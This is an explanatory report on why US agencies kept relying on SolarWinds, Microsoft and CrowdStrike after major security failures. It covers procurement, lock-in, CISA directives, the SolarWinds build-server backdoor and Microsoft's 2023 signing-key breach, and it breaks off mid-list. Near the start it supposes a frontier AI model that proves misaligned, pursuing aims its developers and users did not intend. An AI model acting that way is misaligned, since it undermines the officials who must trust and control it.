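# Continued government reliance on software vendors after major security failures

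## How the US government comes to depend on a software vendor

The United States government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, according to *Cloud Computing* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An earlier GAO study of 24 large agencies found that ten vendors accounted for most of the widely used software licences in fiscal year 2021. Microsoft received 31.3% of the largest licence payments, three times the share of the next firm, Adobe, according to FedScoop's *Software license purchases need better agency tracking, GAO says*.

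Federal agencies kept using three software vendors that had major failures between 2020 and 2024. Russian government hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring product. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

The same question now arises for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Agencies buy them through the same channels as other software, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, says its agreements have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If one of these models proved misaligned, meaning that it tended to pursue aims or take actions that its developers and users did not intend, officials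 would have to decide whether to stop using it. Their handling of the three software vendors is some evidence of how they would decide.

### From purchase to dependence

Dependence builds up in stages, starting with the contract. GSA negotiates prices for the whole government, and agencies then order at those prices. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft that covered the Microsoft 365 office software, the Azure cloud service, tools for detecting attacks, and a product that controls which employees can log in to which systems. Agencies could opt in until September 2026 and keep the discounts on certain products for up to 36 months. Those with the G5 licence, the tier with the advanced security features, also got Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to a year. An agency that takes the whole bundle relies on one supplier for its documents, logins and attack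 detection, so if it later considers leaving, it has to decide about all three together.

The software then needs security approval. For cloud services, which run on the vendor's computers and reach the agency over the internet, most of this work goes through FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses such services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Under a July 2024 White House policy, an agency must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate unless it has a "demonstrable need" for stronger security or finds the assessment file "wholly or substantially deficient". If the agency then does extra work, it must document its reasons.

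After FedRAMP approves a product, a senior official at each agency still has to sign an authorization to operate before the agency can use it. The authorization is a formal acceptance of the risk of running that particular system. People inside and outside government confused FedRAMP's approval with this authorization so often that in 2026 the programme renamed its approval a "certification". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many of them had believed the approval accepted the risk on behalf of the entire government. After a security failure, an official at the agency that depends on the product must decide whether it is still safe enough.

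The approval system also favours existing vendors. A rival without certification must earn it before agencies can use the easier approval route, and even a certified rival needs a new signature from every agency that wants to switch. FedRAMP is now replacing its older process, Rev5, with a faster one called 20x, which FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened to all cloud providers in stages from July 2026. The change may make certification easier for newcomers, but incumbents have time to adapt. Rev5 certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028 if vendors adopt the new rules in the meantime.

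Once the official has signed, technicians connect the product to the agency's other systems. With a login service, for example, an employee signs in once and the service issues a token confirming their identity, which the email, file storage and personnel systems all accept. To replace the service, the agency has to reconnect each of those systems to a new one and test it. A monitoring product such as Orion needs access to the devices on the network, and CrowdStrike's security software works deep inside the operating system of each computer it protects. Such products need this access to be useful, but it also makes their failures more damaging.

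Finally, changing vendors is hard because people have learned the existing product. *What to Make of Microsoft's Year in Cybersecurity* (Grotto, 2022), by a former senior director for cyber policy at the National Security Council, lists the burdens of switching beyond the price of the replacement: staff time, training, lower productivity while users adjust, damaged morale, and disruption if the move goes wrong. Grotto described Windows as ubiquitous in federal agencies and put Microsoft's share of their office software at 85%. The consultancy Omdia produced that figure for a trade association and Google, a Microsoft competitor that helped pay for the work, but few people would dispute that Microsoft's share is large. In a follow-up Omdia survey, 57% of public-sector technology decision-makers said their top reason for choosing a communication and collaboration supplier was less work for their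 IT departments. That reason is sensible, but it favors vendors that agencies already know.

### Switching costs and lock-in

According to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a product has switching costs if a buyer will purchase it repeatedly and will find it costly to change sellers. For a government agency, these costs are the money, time, retraining, and new approvals that a move requires, plus the loss of anything the old product did that the new one cannot do. Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a vendor because the switching costs are higher than it will accept, whatever the product's merits.

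Let *B* be the benefit an agency expects from having the new product instead of the old one, and let *S* be the switching cost. The agency gains by leaving only if *B* > *S*. A security failure raises *B* because it makes the old product look riskier, but it does not reduce *S*. If *B* is positive but smaller than *S*, the agency would prefer the other product but stays because of lock-in. If *B* is zero or negative, the agency stays because it still thinks the old product is at least as good. An outsider who sees only that the agency renewed its contract cannot tell which case applies, and this is the main difficulty in blaming lock-in for any particular renewal.

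Farrell and Klemperer add that vendors compete hard for the first sale, often with low introductory prices, because they can charge more once the customer finds it expensive to leave. Network effects also discourage switching, because a product becomes more valuable to each user as other people adopt it. An office that exchanges documents all day with other offices gains little by changing its software if the others keep theirs.

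Lock-in is "seldom absolute", as Farrell and Klemperer put it, and its strength varies widely between products. Grotto said SolarWinds's customers had a real choice, because they could switch Orion off and then either cancel it or resume using it after a repair. He called customers who had built their whole IT infrastructure on Microsoft products partially locked in, because switching would be a far larger and riskier job. If he is right, lock-in explains Microsoft's survival as a supplier better than it explains SolarWinds's.

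Contract terms can raise the switching cost further. Five of the six agencies GAO examined encountered restrictive software licences as they moved to the cloud. At three agencies, vendors required or encouraged the use of their software on their own cloud infrastructure. At one agency, a contractor had moved the agency's data into a vendor's cloud and made the agency pay to regain ownership of the data when the contract ended. None of the six had complete guidance for managing such terms, although GAO had warned about cloud lock-in as early as 2012. Six agencies are too few to represent the whole government, but GAO chose them at random within size groups rather than seeking out the worst cases.

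The White House budget office has tried to address this problem in advance for AI. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), its director, Russell Vought, told agencies to write their AI contracts to protect against lock-in, so that changing vendors would not become "cost-prohibitive". Examples of these protections include data and models that an agency can move elsewhere, rights to code produced under the contract, and transparent prices. The rules took effect 180 days after April 3, 2025, for new solicitations and renewals. They do not cover AI in national security systems, or common commercial products, such as word processors, that merely have some AI embedded in them.

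### Who can order a product off a network

Each agency head is responsible for the security of that agency's own systems, and no single official can order a product off every federal network. Within an agency, the official who accepted the risk of running a product can later decide that the risk is no longer acceptable. This is the most direct way to drop a vendor, but it leaves the decision with the agency whose work will be disrupted.

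The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can overrule that local judgement at civilian agencies. Its binding operational directives set standing requirements, and its emergency directives deal with immediate threats. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, an emergency directive can require "any lawful action" in operating an agency's information system. The same statute requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, on whose authority CISA acts, to choose the "least intrusive means possible" and to limit the directive to the "shortest period practicable". These limits make the power much better suited to a temporary shutdown than to a permanent ban.

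CISA's directives don't cover national security systems, or military and intelligence systems whose compromise would debilitate their missions. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are responsible for those. The directives also don't bind vendors directly. Under FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*, certified providers must report on their response to directives that concern cloud services, and FedRAMP passes the answers to agencies.

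The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a more permanent way to block risky suppliers. A council of agencies assesses suppliers and can recommend exclusion orders, which stop agencies from buying a product, and removal orders, which make them take it out of their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The law also lets individual agencies exclude risky suppliers from certain purchases on their own (Inside Government Contracts, 2019).

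Officials have hardly used the law. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order under it in 2025, about seven years after it passed, against the software company Acronis, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. That order covered only intelligence agencies. Congress can also legislate against a single product, as it did in December 2022 when it told the White House budget office to write rules for removing TikTok from government devices.

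### Four responses to a failure

When a product fails, the government can patch it, disconnect it temporarily, penalise the vendor, or remove the product. These responses differ mainly in who pays for them. News reports often don't distinguish between them, and a headline about agencies "pulling" a product may refer to a shutdown of a few weeks.

| Response | Does the agency go on using the product? | Who bears most of the cost? |
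|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes, in a corrected version | The vendor's engineers and the agency staff who install the fix |
| Disconnect for a time | Not until officials allow it back | The agency, which does without the product |
| Penalise | Yes | The vendor |
| Remove | No | The agency pays the switching cost, and the vendor loses the business |

Patching is routine, and CISA tightened the rules for it in June 2026. Its new directive gives civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, meaning those that are exposed to attack, already exploited, open to automated attack, and capable of giving an attacker full control. Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

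The model for temporary disconnection is CISA's December 2020 order that civilian agencies immediately "disconnect or power down" Orion (CISA 2020). Within a month, CISA (2021) explained how agencies that had found no further intrusion and accepted the risk should rebuild or upgrade the product. Emergency directives normally end this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA has since closed ten directives from 2019 to 2024, after a review found that they had met their objectives.

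A penalty can be a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or public criticism. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, could penalize a vendor only by criticizing it, since it could recommend changes but not compel them. Losing FedRAMP certification falls somewhere between a penalty and removal, because agencies can then no longer rely on the shared assessment.

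Removal means ending all use of the product, often after a phase-out during which agencies may still run it. Exclusion alone bars an agency from buying anything new from a supplier but lets it keep running the software it already has. Of the four responses, only removal makes the agency bear the whole switching cost, so lock-in should have its strongest effect there.

### Stolen key, poisoned update, faulty update

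The failures also differed in ways that affected which responses made sense. The Microsoft breach involved a signing key, a secret number that a provider uses to show that login tokens are genuine. Anyone who holds the key can make tokens and pose as a user. An agency can do little with a patch, because the weakness is in the vendor's systems and the vendor has to cancel the key. If the agency disconnected the service, it would have to go without email.

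SolarWinds suffered a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches customers through a supplier's product. The intruders altered the company's Orion software before it shipped, and customers installed the altered version as an ordinary update. Agencies that updated promptly, which is normally good practice, let the intruders in. But the agencies ran Orion on their own machines, so they could at least turn it off while they searched for further damage.

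CrowdStrike's faulty update was a mistake, not an attack. Federal law defines information security to include availability (timely and reliable access to information) as well as confidentiality and integrity. The failure harmed availability but exposed no secrets. It gave officials reason to doubt the company's testing, though not to suspect that a foreign intelligence service was inside their networks. An agency that removed the product would have had to find other protection for every computer that ran it.

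## The SolarWinds compromise: disconnection and return

Orion monitors network devices for failures and overload, and administrators commonly give it very broad privileges to do so, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. Anyone who takes over an Orion server can use its accounts to reach every other system that trusts them.

### How the backdoor reached customers

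Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which the US government later blamed for the attack, entered SolarWinds's network long before it put any customer at risk. SolarWinds at first dated the break-in to September 4, 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the intruders soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later moved the date back to as early as January 2019.

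The intruders targeted the build process, the automated step that turns programmers' source code into the finished program that customers install. CrowdStrike, which was helping SolarWinds investigate, describes the method in *SUNSPOT*. A hidden program on a build server checked every second whether an Orion build had started. When one had, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, a concealed way into any computer that later ran the software. After the build finished, it restored the original file, so an engineer who read the source code afterwards would have seen nothing wrong. The intruders had also added checks to keep the swap from causing build errors, which would have led SolarWinds's engineers to look for the cause.

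SolarWinds then signed the finished software with its own certificate, as it did with every release. This signature lets a customer's computer confirm that a file comes from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The intruders had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the check could not detect the change. The company released the altered builds between March and June 2020.

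Once a customer had installed the update, the backdoor contacted an internet address that the intruders controlled, using traffic that looked like Orion's own. For most customers nothing more happened. If an organisation interested the intruders, they replied with a second address, which they used to send commands to the backdoor. CISA therefore warned that contact with the first address did not prove a deeper intrusion, and this distinction later determined which agencies could turn Orion back on. In the networks they chose, the intruders took over privileged accounts and sometimes forged login tokens to read email in Microsoft's cloud.

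The security company FireEye discovered the corrupted updates on December 11, 2020, while investigating a breach, and warned SolarWinds the next day, according to a timeline by the trade publication ChannelE2E. By December 15, several companies had jointly taken control of the first address the backdoors contacted, which disabled those still waiting for instructions. The takeover did not help organisations where the intruders had already moved to other channels.

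### How many organisations the attack reached

About 33,000 customers were paying for Orion maintenance at the time. SolarWinds' *Form 10-K* for 2020 estimates that fewer than 18,000 of them could have installed an altered version. The company could not give an exact figure because Orion runs on customers' own machines. According to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said in February 2021 that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had actually been compromised (about 0.6% of 18,000).

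The intruders chose targets for their intelligence value, so the small share understates the harm. ChannelE2E's timeline, which collects press reports, lists breaches of dozens of email accounts at the Treasury, accounts in 27 US Attorneys' offices, and the account of the head of the Department of Homeland Security. Reuters reported that the intruders obtained information about counter-intelligence investigations and US policy on sanctioning Russians.

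The intruders also used routes other than Orion. Brandon Wales, then acting director of CISA, said in January 2021 that about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. CISA's investigators found that in some cases the intruders had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts. Removing Orion permanently would have closed one important route into an agency but left the others open.

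The number of agencies that ran Orion is harder to establish. FedScoop's *SolarWinds' federal footprint is large, and compromise is a 'nightmare scenario'* reported that The Pulse of GovCon, a market research firm, had searched federal contract records and found at least 32 agencies that had bought Orion since 2006. They bought it through 204 known contracts, whose holders included 48 resellers. The firm called its count "the floor not the ceiling". Some of the 32 may have stopped using Orion years earlier, and only six, among them the Army, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had contracts that were clearly still running. The list also mixes whole departments with small bureaus, so dividing Neuberger's nine by 32 would not give a valid infection rate.

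### From disconnection to return

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 late on Sunday, December 13, 2020. Civilian agencies had until noon the next day to take Orion off their networks, and each department's chief information officer had to attest that it was done. Agencies with the right skills first had to copy the memory of their Orion servers to preserve evidence for investigators. The order was only CISA's fifth emergency directive, according to Defense One's *Feds Race to Turn Off SolarWinds Products Amid Biggest Hack in Years*.

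That weekend, SolarWinds urged its customers to update to version 2020.2.1 HF1 (HF stands for "hotfix", a small urgent correction). CISA instead told agencies to disconnect that version along with the older ones, and to wait for its permission before installing any SolarWinds patch. Nobody outside the company had yet confirmed which versions were clean, and CISA described disconnection as the only known way to limit the damage.

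Even so, CISA planned from the start for agencies to return to Orion. Its directive, *ED 21-01*, was to last until every agency had applied "the forthcoming patch" or CISA ended it in some other way. In the directive, CISA also told agencies to wait for instructions on rebuilding their servers with the latest version, and did not ask them to look for a replacement.

CISA first allowed agencies to reconnect Orion five days later, on December 18. By then it had worked out that only five releases contained the backdoor. Agencies could switch on certain older releases if they had never run one of those five, had searched their networks for the intruders and found no trace, and had blocked Orion's internet traffic. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) kept the ban on patches, so an agency that reconnected had to accept the risk of running old software with publicly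 known flaws.

CISA lifted that ban on December 30. The National Security Agency (NSA) had examined a newer version, 2020.2.1 HF2, and verified that the malicious code was gone. CISA required agencies that still had Orion online to install the new version by the end of the next day.

The January 6, 2021, guidance covered agencies that had installed the backdoor. It grouped networks by the activity investigators could confirm on them.

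| History of the network | Could the agency use Orion? | Main steps before use |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran a backdoored version | Yes | Upgrade to 2020.2.1 HF2 or later |
| Ran one, but the intruders went no further than the first contact | Yes, after reporting its findings to CISA | Rebuild the Orion servers from scratch and change every password they had used |
| Ran one, and the intruders went further | Only after consulting CISA | Keep the servers disconnected and await tailored instructions |

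An agency that could not analyse its systems or search them for signs of the intruders had to assume that the intruders had got in. Whether it could return to using the software therefore depended partly on the records it had kept. GAO later found that agencies varied in how much evidence they had preserved, which limited what investigators could collect.

Every agency that kept using Orion, whatever its history, also had to cut the software off from the public internet, put its main components on separate dedicated machines, keep its logs for at least 180 days and have security staff monitor them. Agencies had to install later SolarWinds updates within 48 hours of release, which is standard security practice but required them to quickly trust the same channel that had delivered the backdoor.

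Most importantly, an agency had to assess the risk of running Orion and accept whatever risk remained. CISA acknowledged that the NSA's examination had shown the known malicious code was absent but could not rule out other weaknesses. The intruders had spent a long time inside the system that built Orion, and CISA thought they were probably well placed to find flaws nobody else knew about. It told agencies to weigh this risk against the benefit of being able to see what was happening on their networks, but did not say which mattered more. After three and a half weeks of central control, the agencies that depended on Orion again had to decide for themselves whether to run it.

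Returning to Orion was probably cheaper for most agencies than switching to a rival product. Rebuilding took a good deal of staff time, but the January guidance allowed agencies to restore their old Orion settings from backup once they had reinstalled the software. With a rival product, they would have had to set up monitoring again from scratch, in addition to the other costs of switching. By making agencies disconnect and rebuild, CISA had already imposed some of the costs of leaving, but leaving was still harder than returning.

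The pause lasted much longer at agencies where the intruders had established themselves. On April 22, 2021, CISA gave those agencies instructions for removing the intruders, with a deadline of noon on July 16, seven months after the original order. CISA and some affected agencies were still working on the response when GAO reviewed it in January 2022. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House oversight committee, complained in *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022) that the clean-up was unfinished more than a year after the compromise was discovered.

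CISA collected status reports from every department that January, but its public guidance does not include a count of the agencies that turned Orion back on. The directive also did not apply to the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had all bought Orion. The best evidence of what customers did next comes from SolarWinds's own accounts.

### What happened to the customer base

Many customers owned their Orion licences outright and paid each year for maintenance, which covered updates and technical support. The maintenance renewal rate is therefore the closest public measure of how many customers stayed. Before the attack it was above 90%. In February 2021 the company expected it to fall to the low or mid 80s for the year, but it was 87% in the first quarter, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*. In December 2021 Ramakrishna told Fortune (2021)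 that renewals were "almost back to our historical levels", but the rate ended the year at 88% and did not recover until later.

| Twelve months to the end of | Maintenance renewal rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 92% |
| 2021 | 88% |
| 2022 | 93% |
| 2023 | 96% |
| 2024 | 97% |

The first two figures come from SiliconANGLE (2024), the third from AllMind AI's *Q4 2022 SolarWinds Corp Earnings Call*, and the last two from SolarWinds' *Form 10-K* for 2024. If these figures are right, the compromise reduced SolarWinds' renewal rate by about four percentage points for one year.

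The true loss of customers was probably somewhat larger, because the renewal rate measures dollars rather than customers, and SolarWinds typically raises its maintenance prices every year. The company calculates the rate by dividing what customers pay to renew the contracts that expire in a period by what they had previously paid for those contracts. If 100 customers each pay $100, eight leave, and the other 92 accept a 5% increase, renewals bring in $9,660 against $10,000 before. The rate is then about 97%, even though 8% of the customers have left. SolarWinds also excludes customers who switch from maintenance to its newer subscriptions. This is reasonable, since they are still customers, but it means that the later figures describe a shrinking group.

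Total revenue is a worse guide to whether customers left, because SolarWinds spun off a large business selling tools to outside IT contractors in July 2021. Revenue fell from $1.02 billion in 2020 to $796.9 million in 2024. The remaining company grew by 5% in 2024, and the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year with it rose from 979 to 1,148.

New sales did much worse than renewals in the months after the attack. In the first quarter of 2021, revenue from new licences was $24.9 million, down 32.7% from a year earlier, while maintenance revenue rose 5.8%. Lock-in would produce roughly this pattern, because new buyers can choose another vendor while existing customers keep the product they have. But licence revenue had already been falling in 2020, which SolarWinds blamed on the pandemic, and the company was steering buyers towards subscriptions. Maintenance revenue also responds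 slowly, because the company spreads each payment over the life of the contract. The comparison is therefore at most weak evidence of lock-in, and it doesn't overturn Grotto's view that SolarWinds's customers could have left if they had wanted to.

The attack also cost SolarWinds money. The company spent between $18 million and $19 million on the clean-up in the first quarter of 2021, some of which its insurers covered, and planned to spend another $20 million to $25 million on security. With quarterly revenue of $256.9 million, it could absorb these costs. It also faced years of litigation, including a securities fraud case that was dismissed by agreement (Winston & Strawn, 2025).

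### The federal customers

Federal agencies renewed at a slightly lower rate than commercial customers in early 2021. SolarWinds's finance chief, Barton Kalsu, told investors that the company was having to work "a little bit harder" to keep them. But its largest customer, which it identified only as being in the federal sector, renewed its contract that quarter and bought a bigger licence. Ramakrishna said he was spending a disproportionate amount of his time with federal customers. Because of the breach, SolarWinds was now talking to chief information officers, where it had once dealt with network engineers, and he thought this gave it the chance of more strategic conversations.

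SolarWinds went on to invest in its federal business. In January 2022 it bought Monalytic, a firm that provides monitoring services in highly secure environments, so that it could offer federal customers round-the-clock support (SolarWinds, 2022). SolarWinds later said that the 2024.2 version of its monitoring suite for the federal government had gained two security certifications and approval for use within the Defense Department, and it directed buyers to GSA prices. This doesn't show that agencies bought the software, but SolarWinds probably would not have sought certification if the federal market had been closed to it.

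No federal agency is publicly known to have dropped Orion for good because of the attack. By the end of April 2021, the only customer of any kind to have announced that it had left was Mimecast, an email security company, which replaced Orion with a Cisco monitoring system. Mimecast had a particular reason to leave, because the hackers had used Orion to compromise a certificate that its own customers relied on. Its switch showed that a technically capable organisation could replace Orion within a few months.

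An agency could have stopped using SolarWinds without announcing it, though, and federal contract records are too poor to rule this out. Dozens of resellers are involved, so a contract that ends under one name may continue under another, or a purchase may never appear in the database. An entry may also not specify the product. Purchase records are weak evidence of use anyway, because an agency that owns its licences can run the software for years after its last payment, and one that has just renewed may have moved most of its monitoring to other products. The company's published renewal rates do not separate federal customers from others. It may also stop publishing them, because in February 2025 it agreed to a sale to the private equity firm Turn/River Capital that would take it off the stock exchange.

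## The 2023 Microsoft email breach and the review board's report

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, runs on Microsoft's machines, whereas Orion runs on the customer's. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email in Exchange Online. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The report is dated March 20, 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it on April 2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

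### From an old key to government mailboxes

Microsoft ran two login systems. The older one, designed more than 20 years earlier, handled consumer accounts such as Hotmail. The newer one, now called Entra, handled accounts for organisations, including government departments. Each system had its own signing keys, and a consumer key was supposed to be valid only for consumer logins.

Providers periodically replace their signing keys so that a stolen key stops working. Microsoft had automated this for Entra and planned to do the same for its consumer system, where staff still changed keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to one of these manual changes, Microsoft stopped making them. It had planned to retire a 2016 key in March 2021, but the key stayed valid, and Microsoft had no alarm to warn its engineers that a key was too old.

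The old key was for consumer accounts and should not have worked on a government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) attributes the failure to a missing check in Exchange. An application that receives a login token has to check that a genuine Microsoft key signed it and that the key is the right kind for the account. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the details needed to check consumer and organisational keys in one shared list, but the software library it gave developers did only the first check. When Microsoft's mail engineers moved Exchange to the shared list in 2022, they assumed the library did both. From then on, Exchange would open an organisation's mailbox for a token signed with a consumer key.

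Storm-0558 obtained the 2016 key, though nobody has established how. The group used it to sign tokens that identified it as a legitimate user, then presented them to the web version of Outlook. It did not need victims' passwords or access to their computers. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The security company Wiz found that the key could also have signed tokens for many other kinds of application, but Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group had used it only for email.

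The group used this access sparingly. Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, and they could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Some of the first State accounts they opened belonged to staff preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

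### The log that caught the intruders

The State Department discovered the breach before Microsoft did. Its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi", which analysed the MailItemsAccessed log of access to mailboxes. The alerts could have had a harmless cause, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

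Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected a device, and took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens with one of its own keys. According to the Board's chronology, Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, about two days before it understood what the key was being used for. The chronology does not explain this order. The intruders then turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens no longer worked.

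The State Department had the log only because it paid for the premium G5 licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about its breach on June 23 and at first reported that the department's data had been stolen on June 21. Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the intruders had had access since June 6. Microsoft turned on the better logging for the victims it had identified, but this captured only new activity, and Microsoft had not collected the earlier records for customers without the premium licence. British investigators also lacked those records and spent their first two days collecting victims' devices, on the early theory that the intruders were stealing tokens from them.

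CISA later re-created the intruders' extraction of email and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving traces in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any victim that had the log could in principle have caught them, but most would probably have missed them. The State Department had three years' experience of hunting for this kind of access, while the Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. Free access to the log would have helped victims work out what they had lost more than it would have helped them notice the break-in.

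Security logs still mattered for dependence on Microsoft because the company charged extra for the logs customers needed to detect a failure in its own systems. An agency that wanted to be better prepared next time had a good reason to buy a more expensive Microsoft licence. The Board wanted all cloud providers to stop selling security logs as an add-on. TechTarget reports that Microsoft addressed the difference in logging between its licence levels in September 2023.

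### The Board's case against Microsoft

Eight federal officials and four private-sector members carried out the review, and they gathered evidence from 20 organisations. They found that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. They gave seven grounds:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It failed to detect the theft of its key and relied on a customer to notice something wrong.
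3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let an employee from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its corporate network.
5. It left inaccurate public statements about the breach uncorrected for months.
6. In January 2024 it disclosed a separate break-in by hackers working for a different state.
7. Its products are so widespread and so critical that it has to meet the highest standards of security, accountability and transparency.

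The first two grounds are hard to dispute. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would no longer have worked by 2023. If its engineers had added the missing check, the intruders could still have read consumer mail, but not State or Commerce Department mail.

The fourth ground is a solid criticism, but it may not explain how the key was stolen. The laptop belonged to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Storm-0558 used the engineer's access between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft believes this break-in led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other time the group got into its network, but it has no direct evidence of a link.

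The sixth ground concerns a separate break-in at Microsoft, which the Board had no remit to investigate. The US government attributes the group responsible to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind the SolarWinds attack. The group read sensitive corporate email and reached some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. The Board took this as evidence that Microsoft's weaknesses went beyond one old key and that Microsoft had not yet dealt with them. The latter criticism is a little harsh, because Microsoft had announced its reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, only in November 2023, about two months before it disclosed the break-in.

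### A wrong explanation, left standing

The fifth ground matters most for an agency deciding whether to keep a product. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and found the likely cause. It said that part of the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and that the crash dump (a copy of what the program held in memory) had mistakenly included the key. According to Microsoft, staff then moved the file to the corporate network, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

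Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but left its public statement unchanged. When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. It published an update on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report. In the update, Microsoft kept its leading hypothesis that mistakes by its staff had let the key out and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account.

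Uren (2024) wrote in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises* that without the file, the crash-dump theory dropped from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". That seems fair, since Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, some of them far-fetched, and was still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its statement were "not material". The Board was right to disagree, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed it. The Board also thought the intruders might have taken other keys. An official who signs an authorization to operate is supposed to accept a known risk, but for six months any official who relied on Microsoft's statement believed that the company had found and fixed the cause.

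Officials also had little chance to check for themselves in 2023, because the decisive evidence was inside Microsoft's systems. After the SolarWinds attack, the NSA could examine a repaired copy of Orion. This time, CISA could not reproduce the forged token because it did not have the key, and only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Microsoft also delayed contacting CISA until it had confirmed more details. CISA's staff found that the company's public statements did not fully explain what else the key could open or whether the intruders might have reached other keys.

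### Comparison with other cloud providers

The third ground bears most closely on whether agencies had a better alternative. The Board spoke to all the major US cloud providers and listed safeguards, each already used by at least one of them. Four of these are directly relevant to the 2023 attack.

| Safeguard | Microsoft's position in 2023 | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check every token against a record of the tokens issued | Its systems accepted tokens it had never issued | Exchange would have rejected the forgeries |
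| Replace keys automatically and often | A key from 2016 still worked | The key would have expired before the attack |
| Give each customer a separate key | One key covered all consumers and, through the flaw, organisations as well | One stolen key would have exposed far fewer accounts |
| Put private markers in genuine tokens | It had no alarm for tokens that its own software could not have produced | Microsoft might have spotted the forgeries itself |

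Google had rebuilt its login system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 Chinese hacking campaign that hit Google and dozens of other companies. Where possible, it now used tokens that it could check against a database and changed its keys automatically. Amazon's cloud service gave each user separate credentials and signed individual requests with narrowly limited keys, so there was no general-purpose token to steal. Oracle gave every customer its own pair of keys. Google's analysts had also linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, so Microsoft had as much warning as its rivals about this kind of attack.

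This makes it hard to argue that the safeguards were impractical for a large provider. It is weaker evidence that a rival would have been safer overall. The Board based its descriptions of Google, Amazon and Oracle on meetings with those companies, which all compete with Microsoft for cloud business. It investigated only Microsoft's breach in depth, and a similar investigation might have found embarrassing problems at the others too. The Board noted that the first safeguard doesn't work for outside applications that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

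### The 25 recommendations

The Board addressed its first two recommendations to Microsoft alone. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan, with dates, for fundamental security reforms and to hold managers at every level responsible for carrying it out. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new features until security had improved substantially. Both recommendations are worded mildly: customers "would benefit" from the plan, and Microsoft's leaders "should consider" the change in priorities.

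The largest group of recommendations covers cloud providers in general, Microsoft included. Besides adopting the technical safeguards, they should:

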